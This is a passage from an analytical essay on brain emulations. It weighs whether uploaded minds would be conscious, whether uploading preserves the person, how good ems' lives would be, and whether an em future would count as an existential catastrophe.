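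Other remarks suggest a disagreement over values. When Hanson gave his ratings, Caplan blamed Hanson's values and said they made Hanson's other "baffling moral views" look sensible. Caplan's claim about infinitely many ems is also hard to reconcile with any doubt about whether ems are conscious. If a total utilitarian thinks there is a probability c that the ems are conscious, with a welfare of 1 each, the world in which humans die has an expected total of 1,000c billion. This exceeds today's 80 billion once c passes 8 percent. With infinitely many ems, any probability above zero would be enough. So someone who admits that he may be wrong about consciousness seems to need a further reason to say that no number of ems would help.

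Caplan had such a reason, and it needn't be an ethical one. He had written a few days earlier that if simulated humans are conscious, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish". If their welfare would be below zero, adding more of them could only make things worse, so a total utilitarian who shared all of Caplan's factual beliefs could accept everything he said about extinction. He may also have been speaking loosely because he was appalled.

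The two explanations differ in what would change Caplan's mind. If he objected only because he thinks ems feel nothing or would suffer, proof that they were conscious and happy should bring him close to Hanson's rating. The proof would make no difference if he thinks that no number of happy ems would be enough, but he would then need a person-affecting or humanist reason for his objection. Peter Gerdes, one of Caplan's readers, suggested that a civilisation able to scan brains could probably also assemble a human genome and bring humans back. This case would help to distinguish the person-affecting reason from the humanist one, because it would restore the species, which is what matters on the survival view, but do nothing for the 8 billion people who had died. Caplan's remark about robots killing everyone Hanson knows suggests that Caplan cared at least partly about those people.

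The dispute therefore reveals more about Hanson's values than about Caplan's, because Caplan never rated a future in which humans die out and are replaced by conscious ems who enjoy their lives. Hanson was willing to accept the loss of all biological humans in exchange for a larger future, which many people would reject even if they were certain that ems were conscious. But his verdict depends as much on his belief that ems have experiences as on this ethical commitment. If he came to think that ems felt nothing, the 1,000 billion units in the fixed case would fall to 0, and by his own reasoning he would agree with Caplan about extinction.

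## Whether emulations are conscious and whether uploading saves the person

The fixed case assumes that every em has experiences and that no em is the same person as the human it came from. Either assumption could be wrong. Ems might have no experiences, or an em might be the same person as the human who was scanned, in which case that person survived the scan.

David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, shows why whether emulations are conscious and whether uploading saves the person are separate questions. If you had a twin who matched you molecule for molecule, your twin would be conscious in just the way you are, but if someone killed you and spared your twin, you would still be dead. So proof that emulations are conscious wouldn't show that anyone survives by becoming one.

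### The argument from gradual replacement

A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever their material, so they expect a faithful em to be conscious. Biological theorists think only living things can be conscious. Chalmers, who leans towards functionalism, grants that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but points out that nobody knows how neurons produce it either.

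In his main argument, he imagines turning a brain into a machine one piece at a time. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) sets it out using a man called Dave, who is watching a loud, colourful basketball game.

1. Surgeons replace one of Dave's neurons with a silicon part that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would. The rest of his brain receives the same signals as before, so he behaves in the same way and notices nothing.
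2. The surgeons carry on until no neurons are left. The resulting system has the same organisation as Dave's brain and still says it is enjoying the game.
3. If this system isn't conscious, Dave's consciousness must have either vanished at a single replacement or faded over many.
4. If it vanished, one neuron made the difference between vivid experience and none. Nothing else in nature seems to work like that.
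5. If it faded, then at some point Dave saw murky brown where the players wore bright yellow, and heard a distant rumble instead of a roaring crowd, while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. A rational person with no malfunction would have been badly wrong about his own experience.
6. Both possibilities are hard to believe, so Dave probably stayed conscious throughout, and the silicon system is conscious too.

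Chalmers concludes that any two systems with the same causal organisation have the same experiences. He therefore rejects the objection that a simulated brain is no more conscious than a simulated rainstorm is wet. Wetness depends on what something is made of, but on his view consciousness depends only on organisation, so a simulated brain can be conscious just as a simulated computer is a computer.

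### Objections from biology and physical structure

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues that the surgeons could never replace even the first neuron with a perfect silicon substitute. Some neurons apparently fire to clear away waste from their own metabolism, so a perfect substitute would need a silicon metabolism. One reply is that a program could calculate when the waste would build up and send the signal at that moment, so the other neurons would receive the same signals as before. Seth would say that calculating a metabolism is not the same as having one. That may be true, but it is an objection only if metabolism itself matters for consciousness, which a functionalist denies.

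Seth's objection is stronger against the ems that companies would build than against the perfect replacements that Chalmers's argument requires. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth lists features of the brain that a digital computer might only approximate, including continuous electromagnetic fields, precise timing and freely diffusing neurotransmitters. Most scientists think approximation is at least possible. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) cites a calculation that quantum effects in the brain would disappear within 10⁻¹³ seconds or less, while neural events take at least a thousandth of a second, which suggests that standard numerical methods could simulate the brain in principle. But Hanson asks only for a model "good enough" to reproduce a person's general behaviour, and such an em could satisfy every employer while lacking some detail that consciousness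 requires.

Mogensen accepts perfect replacements for the sake of argument, but looks for a way to avoid the conclusion. He supposes that Dave's experience of the game is one particular pattern of activity across his whole brain. The pattern stays the same as the surgeons work, but it gradually becomes unclear whether what has the pattern still counts as a brain. On this view, it is indeterminate halfway through whether Dave is having the original vivid experience, and he definitely isn't having any other, such as one with duller colours. By the end, he definitely isn't having any experience at all, even though his experience never faded and no single neuron's replacement ended it.

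This reply depends on two debatable assumptions, that consciousness has vague boundaries and that each experience is a pattern involving the whole brain. It also gives no reason to think silicon can't support experience. But it shows that a biological theorist can resist Chalmers's argument without saying anything absurd about Dave.

Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a physical system's power to affect itself, leads to a different objection. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) describe a result by Findlay and colleagues, who argue that if the theory is right, a conventional computer can reproduce everything another system does without having the same experiences. The computer's circuits have their own causal structure, which can be very different from that of the system they simulate. On this theory, the same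 em could be conscious on one kind of hardware and not on another, and its employer and friends would not notice the difference.

Kanai and Ma are functionalists, but they agree that behaving like a person isn't enough to make something conscious. A giant lookup table listing the right response to every possible series of inputs would behave just like a person, yet its internal workings would be nothing like a brain's. They argue that a simulation shares the original's experiences if consciousness depends on causal organisation and the simulation physically has that organisation, including how its internal parts would respond to interference. Anyone who denies that an em is conscious should therefore say what it lacks. Seth and the integrated information theorists can both do so, but nobody knows how to test whether what they name matters for consciousness.

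Chalmers's argument makes it reasonable to take em consciousness seriously, and perhaps to think it more likely than not if the copy is very exact. It doesn't justify the certainty assumed in the fixed case.

### Whether the person survives the scan

People who believe in bodily continuity think a person lasts only as long as their brain or living body, so they consider a destructive scan fatal. In the current method, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, technicians chemically fix the brain after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice.

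People who believe in psychological continuity think a person persists through a chain of memories, intentions and other mental states, each helping to cause later ones. An em would remember its original's childhood and continue its original's plans because of what the scan recorded. If the em is conscious, people who hold this view are likely to say the person has survived.

Copying is a problem for the psychological view. Suppose a company destroys Dave's brain and starts two ems from the scan. Both have his memories, but they can't both be Dave. They would then be the same individual, yet the company could delete one while the other kept working. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, compares this to an early embryo that splits into identical twins, neither of which is the same individual as the embryo. Calling only one of the ems Dave would be arbitrary. But if neither is Dave, the psychological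 view implies that he died because the company started two ems instead of one.

Parfit thought we should care less about identity. According to Chalmers, he considered a person whose brain halves are put into separate bodies, and argued that the original person is not identical to either resulting person but is related to both in the way that matters. On this view, Dave can look forward to both ems' lives much as he looks forward to next week, even though he won't strictly be either of them.

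Now suppose the scan leaves Dave's body unharmed. The man who walks out of the clinic seems to be Dave, who keeps his house and marriage, and the em seems to be only a copy. But if the em isn't Dave while the man is alive, it's hard to see how destroying the man's brain could turn it into Dave. Some philosophers accept that it could, because they think a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. That makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to someone else. A follower of Parfit can say that Dave continues as both, but that doesn't settle which of them should keep the house.

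Chalmers also gives an argument that uploading preserves the person. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months, and he stays conscious throughout. It's hard to believe that any single operation kills him, so he seems to survive them all. The surgeons could also do the same work in hours, minutes or seconds. If he survives those faster versions, he would seem to survive an instant replacement too, which is much like a destructive scan. Someone who thinks the scan is fatal can answer that the intermediate stages matter, just as a ship may remain the same ship if its owners replace the planks one at a time, but not if they burn it and build another.

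Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive a destructive scan, but says he would hesitate before having one. He is more confident that they would survive gradual replacement. But all the available methods that can scan a brain in enough detail for an emulation destroy it.

Ems' own beliefs would be poor evidence about whether uploading saves the person. Each em would remember entering the clinic and waking up as software, whether or not the original had died. Hanson expects economic competition to favour uploads who treat the end of a copy as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party. Most ems might therefore find Parfit's view obvious only because ems who disagreed had made fewer copies.

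### What philosophers think

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers whether someone whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation survives or dies. About 1,000 answered.

| Question | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Teletransporter that rebuilds the body from new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |

These figures include people who only leaned towards an answer. Philosophers could have chosen death because they think the em would feel nothing or because they think it would be someone else, and the figures don't separate the two reasons. Comparing them with the answers about the teletransporter helps a little, because the teletransporter produces a living body that nearly everyone would expect to be conscious. A smaller share of philosophers think it kills, which suggests that doubts about digital consciousness account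 for some of the pessimism about uploading. The comparison is rough, since more people answered the teletransporter question.

In the same survey, 43.7 percent favoured a psychological view of personal identity and only 19.1 percent a biological one. Many philosophers who accept the psychological view must therefore either doubt that an em would be conscious or think that a scan breaks the continuity their view requires. Respondents were less pessimistic about machine consciousness in general. 39.2 percent accepted that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 26.8 percent rejected it. Someone who trusts this group's judgment should be doubtful about uploading but not dismiss it.

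### What brain emulation research could settle

In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, showed a model of a fruit fly's brain controlling a simulated body that walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model can't form memories because its connections don't change with experience. A human emulation with this defect might seem like the original person for a few minutes, but it could hardly continue that person's life.

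Nobody has yet recorded any animal's whole brain at the level of single neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that the closest attempts cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons. Researchers have mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, which is 0.00007 percent of the whole. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and costs roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. Even at $100 each, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion.

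Maps also leave out much of what an em would need. A researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute says a wiring diagram doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain, and wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. Stanford researchers are planning a "digital twin" of the human brain, based on five years of new data, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. The Allen Institute expects a human emulation to take a few more decades.

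This research could settle some of the factual disputes. If engineers built a part that took over a neuron's work without disturbing its neighbours, Seth would have to give up his claim that this is impossible. If they kept failing, Chalmers's thought experiment would look less relevant to real ems. Experiments could also show which details a brain needs to keep its memories. Gizmodo's *This survey asked neuroscientists if memories can be extracted from the dead* reports that most of the 312 neuroscientists surveyed thought memories have a lasting physical basis but disagreed about what it is. If a scan misses that basis, the em won't remember its original's life, and even people who hold the psychological view should deny that the person survived.

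A perfect emulation would say it was conscious for the same reason its original did, because it would reproduce the processes that led the original to say so. We therefore couldn't learn from its testimony whether functionalists are right. No experiment could settle whether the original person survived either, since people can agree on what happened to the brain and what the emulation remembers and still disagree about survival. Chalmers expects people to stop worrying once they have friends with partly artificial brains who seem normal. He is probably right, but that would be more a change in what people find believable than a discovery.

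### The four combinations

Suppose companies scan a thousand people, the top of Hanson's range, and run a billion copies of each, giving the trillion ems in the fixed case. The table gives totals in billions; today's total is 80. An em that feels nothing has a welfare of 0. In the person-affecting column, each scanned person counts once, however many copies there are.

| Are ems conscious? | Is uploading survival? | Total utilitarian | Person-affecting, existing people only | Humanist |
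|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1,096 if humans retire, 1,000 if they die | 96 if humans retire, almost 0 if they die | Goods view: can be good even if humans die. Survival view: terrible if they die |
| Yes | No | 1,096 or 1,000 | 96 or 0, and each destructive scan is a death | The same |
| No | Yes | 96 or 0 | 96 or 0, and scanned people persist without experiences | Both views: terrible if humans die |
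| No | No | 96 or 0 | 96 or 0, and each destructive scan is a death | Both views: terrible if humans die |

Total utilitarians need to know whether ems are conscious, but not whether an em is the same person as the human who was scanned. If ems are conscious, the em world is far better than today's. If they aren't, total utilitarians join Caplan in condemning the version in which humans die. They would still slightly prefer the version in which humans become rich retirees to today's world, just as they would if any other machine had made people richer. In the longer run, they would fear Bostrom's scenario of a busy civilisation without conscious minds.

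The third row, where the person survives as an em that isn't conscious, makes sense if having the right memories and habits is enough to be a particular person. Chalmers calls this a "zombified existence" and thinks it would have much less meaning and value. Someone who thinks welfare is getting what one wants might still give these ems a score above 0. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes that some accounts of moral status don't require consciousness.

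If uploading isn't survival, a person-affecting view counts each destructive scan as a death, and a company that sells scans as a route to immortality is killing its customers. But a thousand deaths subtract only about 12,000 units from the retirees' 96 billion. Hanson suggested in 1994 that many early uploads could be cryonics patients, who are already legally dead, so there might be even fewer deaths. If uploading *is* survival, it saves a thousand people, an equally small share of 8 billion. The em world does almost nothing to save existing people unless many more of them can upload, because nearly all ems would descend from so few people.

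That changes if every copy's welfare counts as a benefit to its original. The thousand scanned people would then have 1,000 billion units between them, and someone who counted only existing people would prefer that world to today's, even if everyone else had died. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* leaves open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. Hardly anyone would say that copying a person a billion times makes that person's life a billion times better, but anyone who accepts Parfit's view and adds up welfare needs a reason to reject that conclusion.

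Humanists who hold the goods view care whether ems are conscious, because a joke isn't worth much if it amuses nobody. They may also care whether uploading preserves identity if they want a particular friendship or marriage to last. Those who hold the survival view care whether *Homo sapiens* survives, and the species could die out even if ems were conscious and individual people survived as ems.

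Broad access to uploading would make personal survival matter far more. Suppose all 8 billion people have destructive scans and live as retired ems, each with a welfare of 12. If the ems are conscious and the people have survived as them, existing people have 96 billion units. If either condition fails, existing people have 0, because the scans killed them. A total utilitarian who thinks ems are conscious would value this world equally whether the original people survived or 8 billion equally happy replacements took their places.

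Uploading benefits the person who uploads only if the emulation is conscious and is still that person. Let s be the probability that both are true. If uploading offers a welfare of 12 instead of 10, it is worth it only if 12s > 10, which means s must be above 83 percent. If it offers 1,400 years at today's quality of life, worth 350, s only has to exceed about 3 percent. Someone who thinks emulations are 70 percent likely to be conscious, and that a person has a 50 percent chance of surviving uploading if they are, should put s at 35 percent, and so should refuse the first offer and accept the second.

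People could avoid most of the risk of uploading by waiting until they were about to die. A destructive scan would then shorten their lives by days instead of decades, so even a small chance of surviving as an emulation would be worth taking, as long as that life was better than no life at all.

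## Whether emulations' lives would be worth living

Conscious ems could still have terrible lives. In the fixed case with rich retirees, lowering the ems' average welfare from 1 to −0.1 reduces total welfare from 1,096 billion to −4 billion.

As long as the ems' average welfare is above zero, no change in their number could bring the total below the retirees' 96 billion. Doubling the number of ems takes the total to 2,096 billion if their average welfare is 1, but to −104 billion if it is −0.1. A total utilitarian deciding whether to welcome the em world should therefore worry more about how ems would live than about how many there would be.

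### Hanson's reasons for optimism

Hanson thinks em poverty would be much less unpleasant than human poverty. In a passage of *The Age of Em* quoted by Econlib, he says that poor ems would work most of the time but need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, sickness, grime or sudden unexpected death. Most would have at least modestly challenging jobs, very good entertainment in their time off, and a comfortable retirement once they could no longer compete. Poverty would also carry less shame, since nearly everyone they knew would be poor. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, he added that ems' bodies and surroundings would look luxurious to us. Another participant replied that ems who cared about such things would lose out to ems who thought only about their jobs. But a beautiful office needn't distract ems from their work, so they might well have the luxury even if they hardly noticed it.

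Hanson also argues that people underrate poor lives. In *Lift Up Your Eyes*, he writes that poor lives usually contain plenty of joy and satisfaction, though less than rich ones, and he recommends a documentary about Haitians who rejoice amid devastation. An American survey that Caplan cites in his lecture notes on happiness research offers some support. Roughly 80 percent of the poorest fifth call themselves "very happy" or "pretty happy", compared with 90 percent of the richest fifth. But few of those people live near subsistence, and none work as ems would.

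Hanson's third reason is selection. He predicted in 1994 that cheap copying would make Darwinian evolution of values a powerful force again, and that most ems would come to value life even when it was hard or short. This is probably right, but it concerns what ems would want, and they might want to live even if they did not enjoy their lives.

### Whether owners would use pain

Employers in advanced industries rarely inflict pain on their workers. In his book, Hanson infers from this that pain is a poor motivator for such jobs, and so would rarely be useful with ems. Caplan objects that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. He compares ems who couldn't quit to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed and built a bomb quickly. Hanson answered that Soviet and Nazi slaves were not known for their productivity, and Caplan replied that the camps existed to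 crush enemies, not to maximise output.

Caplan also argues that slave owners often offered rewards as well as threats because they didn't know how much each slave could do. A harsh quota would have made them punish people who were already doing their best. For example, an owner who executed everyone below the 90th percentile of output would kill 90 percent of the workforce. An em's owner would know far more about what it could do, having watched other copies of the same person do the same job.

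Hanson gives his fullest reply in *Oarsman Pay Parable*. A boss who can see each rower in a galley can whip the ones who slack. If he can see only the ship's speed, he has to punish the whole crew or nobody. If he knows only when the ship arrived, rowing harder barely changes a rower's chance of a beating, because weather and luck affect the arrival time so much. Harsher punishment doesn't help, because the boss still can't tell who deserves it. Workers also notice things their boss can't, such as a change in the wind, and he has to give them a reason to act on what they notice. Resentful workers can sabotage the voyage in ways he may never detect, and frightened ones think less clearly. Hanson argues that all these problems grow as work becomes more complex, and that knowing an em's general abilities would solve only a small part of them.

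The history of slavery is less settled than either man's argument suggests. Hanson reports that owners beat slaves in skilled and urban jobs less often than field slaves, and paid them more. But the economist Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, judged Hanson's review of the literature too hasty and some of its statements wrong. Historians also disagree about why slaves in the American South picked cotton ever faster before 1860. Olmstead and Rhode credit new varieties of cotton that were easier to pick, while *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”* (2015), a guest post on a history blog, draws on the testimony of former slaves to argue that torture was the ultimate cause. If the post is right, pain can raise output in simple work that an overseer can measure. Hanson can accept that, since such work resembles the galley in which the boss sees every rower. But then his case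 that ems would escape such treatment holds only for jobs where each worker's output is hard to measure.

Caplan's own prediction about docility makes widespread torture less likely. He points out that docile slaves are more profitable because owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them. An owner who can copy willing workers has little reason to torture reluctant ones. The worst-treated ems might then be the copies that employers threaten in order to test their limits. Suppose employers torture 50 copies of each of a thousand people, each with a welfare of −1,000. That subtracts 50 million units, which is horrifying but tiny compared with the ems' 1,000 billion.

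Regular punishment would make the outcome much worse. If 1 percent of ems had a welfare of −100 and the rest had a welfare of 1, the ems' total would be −10 billion. Including the retirees would raise the total to 86 billion, barely better than today, and anyone who accepts the asymmetry would put it at −904 billion. Hanson gives good reasons to expect that most employers wouldn't punish ems this way. But total utilitarians need stronger assurance than that, because the suffering of a small minority of tortured ems could cancel out the good in all the other lives.

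### Whether the most efficient work would be enjoyable

Even an owner who never hurts anyone might prefer unhappy workers. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns against judging ems' lives by how we would feel if we had to work constantly and never saw our families again, since an em might feel quite differently. Surveys of people today are a slightly better guide, and their results are encouraging. The average rating is about 3.1 on a happiness scale from 1 to 4, and people report more good feelings than bad.

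Bostrom doesn't think we can learn much about ems from these figures, because an em's mood would be easy to adjust with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. An owner who wanted the highest return would choose the most productive mood. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes how digital minds could have lives full of happiness and free of pain, but in an unregulated em economy that would happen only if it were profitable. Hanson assumes that nobody can rewrite an em's mind, though he allows for mental tweaks. Employers could also try thousands of drugs on copies without understanding why any worked, or copy whoever already had the right temperament.

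People may be happy because happiness was useful to their ancestors, in which case it might be useful to ems too. But Bostrom suggests that it may have been useful mainly as a signal. Cheerful people are more popular because they look healthy, well regarded and confident about the future. Evolution may therefore have made humans more cheerful than their work requires. He also suggests that joyful workers may waste energy or have creative ideas that their employers don't want, and that the most productive attitude in most jobs may be an anxious determination to avoid mistakes. He imagines someone on a steep treadmill, in pain and out of breath, who will get no break until they die in 49 years.

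On the other hand, ems need not suffer injury or illness, and they could work in virtual palaces or beside virtual lagoons at little cost. Bostrom says the em economy could be close to paradise if people do most jobs best in a state of "joyful eagerness". He doesn't claim to know which mood would prevail, and neither Hanson nor Caplan has evidence that settles the question. Making miserable workers a little happier today probably doesn't make them less productive. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that the most productive mood is a pleasant one.

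How much this uncertainty matters depends on how bad ems' lives could be. Suppose a total utilitarian thinks ems will have a welfare of 1 with probability p, and of −1 otherwise. With rich retirees, the em world has a higher expected total welfare than today's world if p is above 49 percent. If the bad case is −10 instead, p must be above 91 percent.

Bostrom recommends keeping some way to intervene if things go wrong, and perhaps an "escape hatch" that would let ems choose oblivion if their lives became worse than nothing. If miserable ems used it, the hatch would keep em welfare from staying below that level. But each em who left would make room for copies of ems who stayed, so eventually nearly all ems might be the kind who never leave, however bad their lives become.

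### How theories of welfare judge a contented worker

An emulation might spend nearly all her waking hours checking invoices, enjoy it and want to carry on, but have no friends or other interests. Philosophers disagree about whether such a life would be good for her.

Hedonists think welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering, so they would say her life is as good as it feels. Preference theorists think it consists of getting what one wants, which she does. But many of them count only idealised preferences, which Tomasik (2006) describes in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* as what someone would want if they were wiser and had more knowledge and experience. If she would want friends once she had tried having some, her life is going less well than she thinks. Objective-list theorists think certain things are good for us whether or not we enjoy or want them. If their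 list resembles Bostrom's catalogue of love, play, art and conversation, she has almost nothing on it. That would put her welfare near zero, and it would fall below zero only if the list also included things that are bad in themselves, such as isolation or servitude.

The theories diverge in other ways if we change the example.

| Em | Hedonist | Preference theorist | Objective-list theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
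| Enjoys her work, wants to continue, has no friends | Positive | Positive, unless she would want something else on reflection | Near zero or below |
| Anxious all day, wants to continue, has no friends | Negative | Positive, with the same exception | Near zero or below |
| Enjoys her work because of a drug she would refuse on reflection | Positive | Possibly negative | Near zero or below |

If all ems were like the contented worker, and a hedonist scored her life at 1, a preference theorist at 2 and an objective-list theorist at −0.1, their welfare totals with rich retirees would be 1,096 billion, 2,096 billion and −4 billion. Three total utilitarians who held these theories could therefore agree on every fact about ems' lives and still disagree about whether the em world was better than today's.

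The anxious worker is the most worrying of the three because she is the one that competition might produce. Tomasik notes that wanting and liking appear to be separate systems in the brain. He imagines an artificial mind whose emotional centre sends the correct signal, but the signal is reversed on its way to the motivational centre, so the mind pursues what makes it suffer. Even if no one tampers with a mind, selection for hard work could have a similar effect by favouring ems whose determination doesn't depend on enjoyment.

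Tomasik answers that people who want something they don't like usually wish they didn't want it, as many addicts do, and that we should give weight to this wish. That works for addicts, but the typical em might not have such a wish, because employers would have strong reason to avoid copying ems who had second thoughts about working. A preference theorist would then have to either call her life good or rely heavily on what she would want if she were wiser.

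### Why wanting to live is weak evidence

People sometimes want to go on living for reasons that have little to do with whether their lives are good. They may fear dying or feel needed by someone. A person can look forward to next week's holiday and still not want to create someone else to live the same life from the start. People also don't always choose what they think will make them happiest. *The Opposite of What Robin Says*, a post by Caplan, quotes Hanson's own observation that people expect to choose money over sleep, friends and a shorter commute even though they think they will be less happy as a result.

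Selection makes an em's wish to continue even weaker evidence that its life is good. Suppose that ems are as likely to have bad lives as good ones. If 95 percent of those with good lives wanted to continue, but only 30 percent of those with bad lives did, then learning that an em wanted to continue would raise the chance that its life was good from 50 to 76 percent. But an economy that copies only willing ems might raise those shares to 99 and 98 percent. Learning that an em wanted to continue would then leave the chance that its life was good at about 50 percent.

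Asking ems whether they would rather be conscious or switched off for the next hour, with the same pay either way, would be more informative. Tomasik thinks that when people say they are glad to be alive and not temporarily unconscious, we should generally accept that their lives are above zero at that moment. Fear of death would not affect the answer, since the em will wake up again. But a workaholic might choose to stay awake without enjoying it, so the answer still measures wanting more directly than liking.

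On LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong raised a similar objection to Hanson's future. He argued that uploads might want to live and yet be unhappy, and that their owners would delete them in great numbers. Their wish to live would then make the world worse, because so many of them would lose what they wanted most.

Hanson answered that Armstrong seemed to think the typical animal and human in history had lives not worth living, and would prefer that they had never existed. Hanson said that someone who believed this would see people like themselves as rare exceptions and would want to stop change to keep such people in charge. Armstrong replied, "I'd prefer that their lives were better, rather than there were more of them." He said he would gladly accept a world without mathematicians, men, academics or any copy of himself if that would prevent Hanson's scenario. He also argued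 that we can use a moral theory to guide our choices about the future without having to decide whether the past should have happened.

Hanson is right that anyone who condemns em lives just for being poor, hard and short must also condemn most human lives. But Armstrong can think past lives were worth living and still prefer 100 billion ems at welfare 10 to a trillion at welfare 1, although a total utilitarian would be indifferent. The comparison with history also doesn't show that em lives would be good. Evolution shaped our ancestors to raise children, and whatever pleasure they took in life helped them do that or at least didn't hinder it. Ems would be selected for productivity at work, which might favor a different mixture of feelings.

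### Whether deleting a copy kills someone

Hanson accepts that any competitive future contains a lot of death, if every copy that ends counts as a death. But he denies that emulations would often feel terror about it, because their reaction depends on their psychology and how they think about what is happening.

If 600 billion of the trillion ems were spurs that each worked for eight subjective hours, 1.8 trillion spurs would end every subjective day. It matters a great deal whether each ending is a death or more like a lapse of memory.

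Suppose a woman takes a drug at noon that will prevent her from remembering the afternoon. Now suppose an em copies itself at noon, the copy works until six, and its employer then deletes it. In both cases, someone the next day remembers everything up to noon but nothing of what the woman or the copy did afterwards. If survival depends on memory and character, the two cases are very similar, and the copy has lost only an afternoon. If it depends on the continuation of a particular running mind, the woman survives but the copy dies, because the original em was running separately all afternoon.

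On the first view, deleting a copy is worse the longer it has run. A copy that has worked for twenty years has friendships, skills and plans that the original never had, and deletion destroys them. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* suggests merging a copy's memories into a similar copy instead of deleting it, but doesn't know whether this is feasible. Owners could also let old copies retire, as Hanson expects some to do.

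Calling the deletion a death does not change a hedonistic total utilitarian's sum of welfare. The value of the copy's afternoon depends on how good or bad it felt, and if another em then uses the hardware and enjoys its time equally, no welfare is lost. Fear would matter, because it is unpleasant. A preference theorist might also subtract something for a copy's unfulfilled wish to live, even if it felt no fear. In the table, each em has a hypothetical welfare of 1 before any such deduction, and a thwarted wish to live subtracts 1.1.

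| How to count deletion (rich retirees, totals in billions) | Total utilitarian | Existing people only | With the asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of memory | 1,096 | 96 | 96 |
| Death, with no thwarted wish | 1,096 | 96 | 96 |
| Death, with a thwarted wish to live | −4 | 96 | −4 |

The last row assumes that every em dies wanting to live, which is too pessimistic, since employers would prefer to copy ems who don't mind deletion. It also treats a thwarted wish as equally bad for a spur and for an em at the end of a long career. But it shows why Armstrong's objection is strongest for someone who thinks welfare depends on getting what one wants. That person would also have to welcome selection that produced ems who didn't care whether they lived.

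The figure for existing people never changes, because it covers only people alive before the first ems. But if deletion is death, deleting a running copy seriously harms it whenever it would otherwise have had a good future, even if creating it did not benefit it. Someone who holds the goods view might object to deletion for a different reason, because a copy that makes a friend at two o'clock will miss the friendship that would have followed.

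People who think of copies as their own future selves may still disagree about whether having more copies is better. In *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, Eliezer Yudkowsky says he doesn't care about having more future selves but wants as large a share of them as possible to be happy. This would explain why copying someone a billion times doesn't make that person's life a billion times better. It would also give anyone about to be scanned a reason to ask how the worst-treated copies live. If one copy in ten is miserable, a person who thinks this way should treat the scan as a one in ten chance of misery, no matter how many copies an employer makes.

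## What an emulation future must be compared with to count as a catastrophe

A total utilitarian who thinks ems have lives worth living prefers the em world to today's, but might still call it an existential catastrophe if humanity could have had a far better future instead. Whether the em world is a catastrophe therefore depends on which future we compare it with, and on who counts as a survivor and what counts as a good outcome.

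### How definitions of catastrophe carry values

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he reworded this as a risk that such life will die out too early or will permanently and drastically lose its "potential for desirable future development".

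Ems would count as "Earth-originating intelligent life", since people on Earth would make them from human brains and they would be clever enough to do human jobs. If every biological human died and a trillion ems lived on, intelligent life would not have gone extinct in Bostrom's sense. The em world could then be an existential catastrophe only by destroying the potential for "desirable" development, and Bostrom leaves readers to decide what is desirable. Even the extinction part of his definition depends on a value judgment, since he wrote in 2002 that if it really were better not to exist, humanity's collective suicide would not count as an existential disaster.

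A small change in the definition of existential catastrophe can decide whether ems count as survivors. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) considers a definition that refers to intelligent and *sentient* life. Ems that are intelligent but feel nothing would count as survivors under Bostrom's wording but not under this one. Greaves adds that even a takeover by unfeeling machines need not be a catastrophe, because the machines might create many other minds with good lives.

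### Two meanings of "human extinction"

Some people use "humanity" to mean only *Homo sapiens*, while others also include our successors, sometimes only if they have a moral status comparable to ours. Ord, for example, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and *Are existential risks just about humanity?* explains that this includes our descendants' potential.

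Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, points out that two people who both oppose human extinction can therefore disagree about whether to build ems. One might want to ban ems because they could replace *Homo sapiens*, while the other might want to build them because minds with backup copies could survive a pandemic or an asteroid. If ems then killed every biological human, the first person would say that humanity had gone extinct, and the second that it had survived. Torres compares the killing, on the broad meaning of "humanity", to genocide rather than to the murder of everyone.

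Neither meaning determines how bad the event would be. Someone can use the broad meaning and still condemn the killing, or use the narrow one and think a peaceful handover to ems would be an improvement. Torres would call the second person a "pro-extinctionist", which is accurate on the narrow meaning but isn't an argument against the view.

Defining humanity by its abilities or achievements also changes what counts as survival. Finneron-Burns imagines a disaster that leaves one man and one woman who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. *Homo sapiens* would still exist, but that would reassure hardly anyone who worries about extinction. She also discusses Frick's case in which each human generation starts from scratch, unaware that any earlier one existed. Frick thinks that much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost, although the species survived. Ems who remembered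 human history would preserve some of what the humans in Frick's case had lost.

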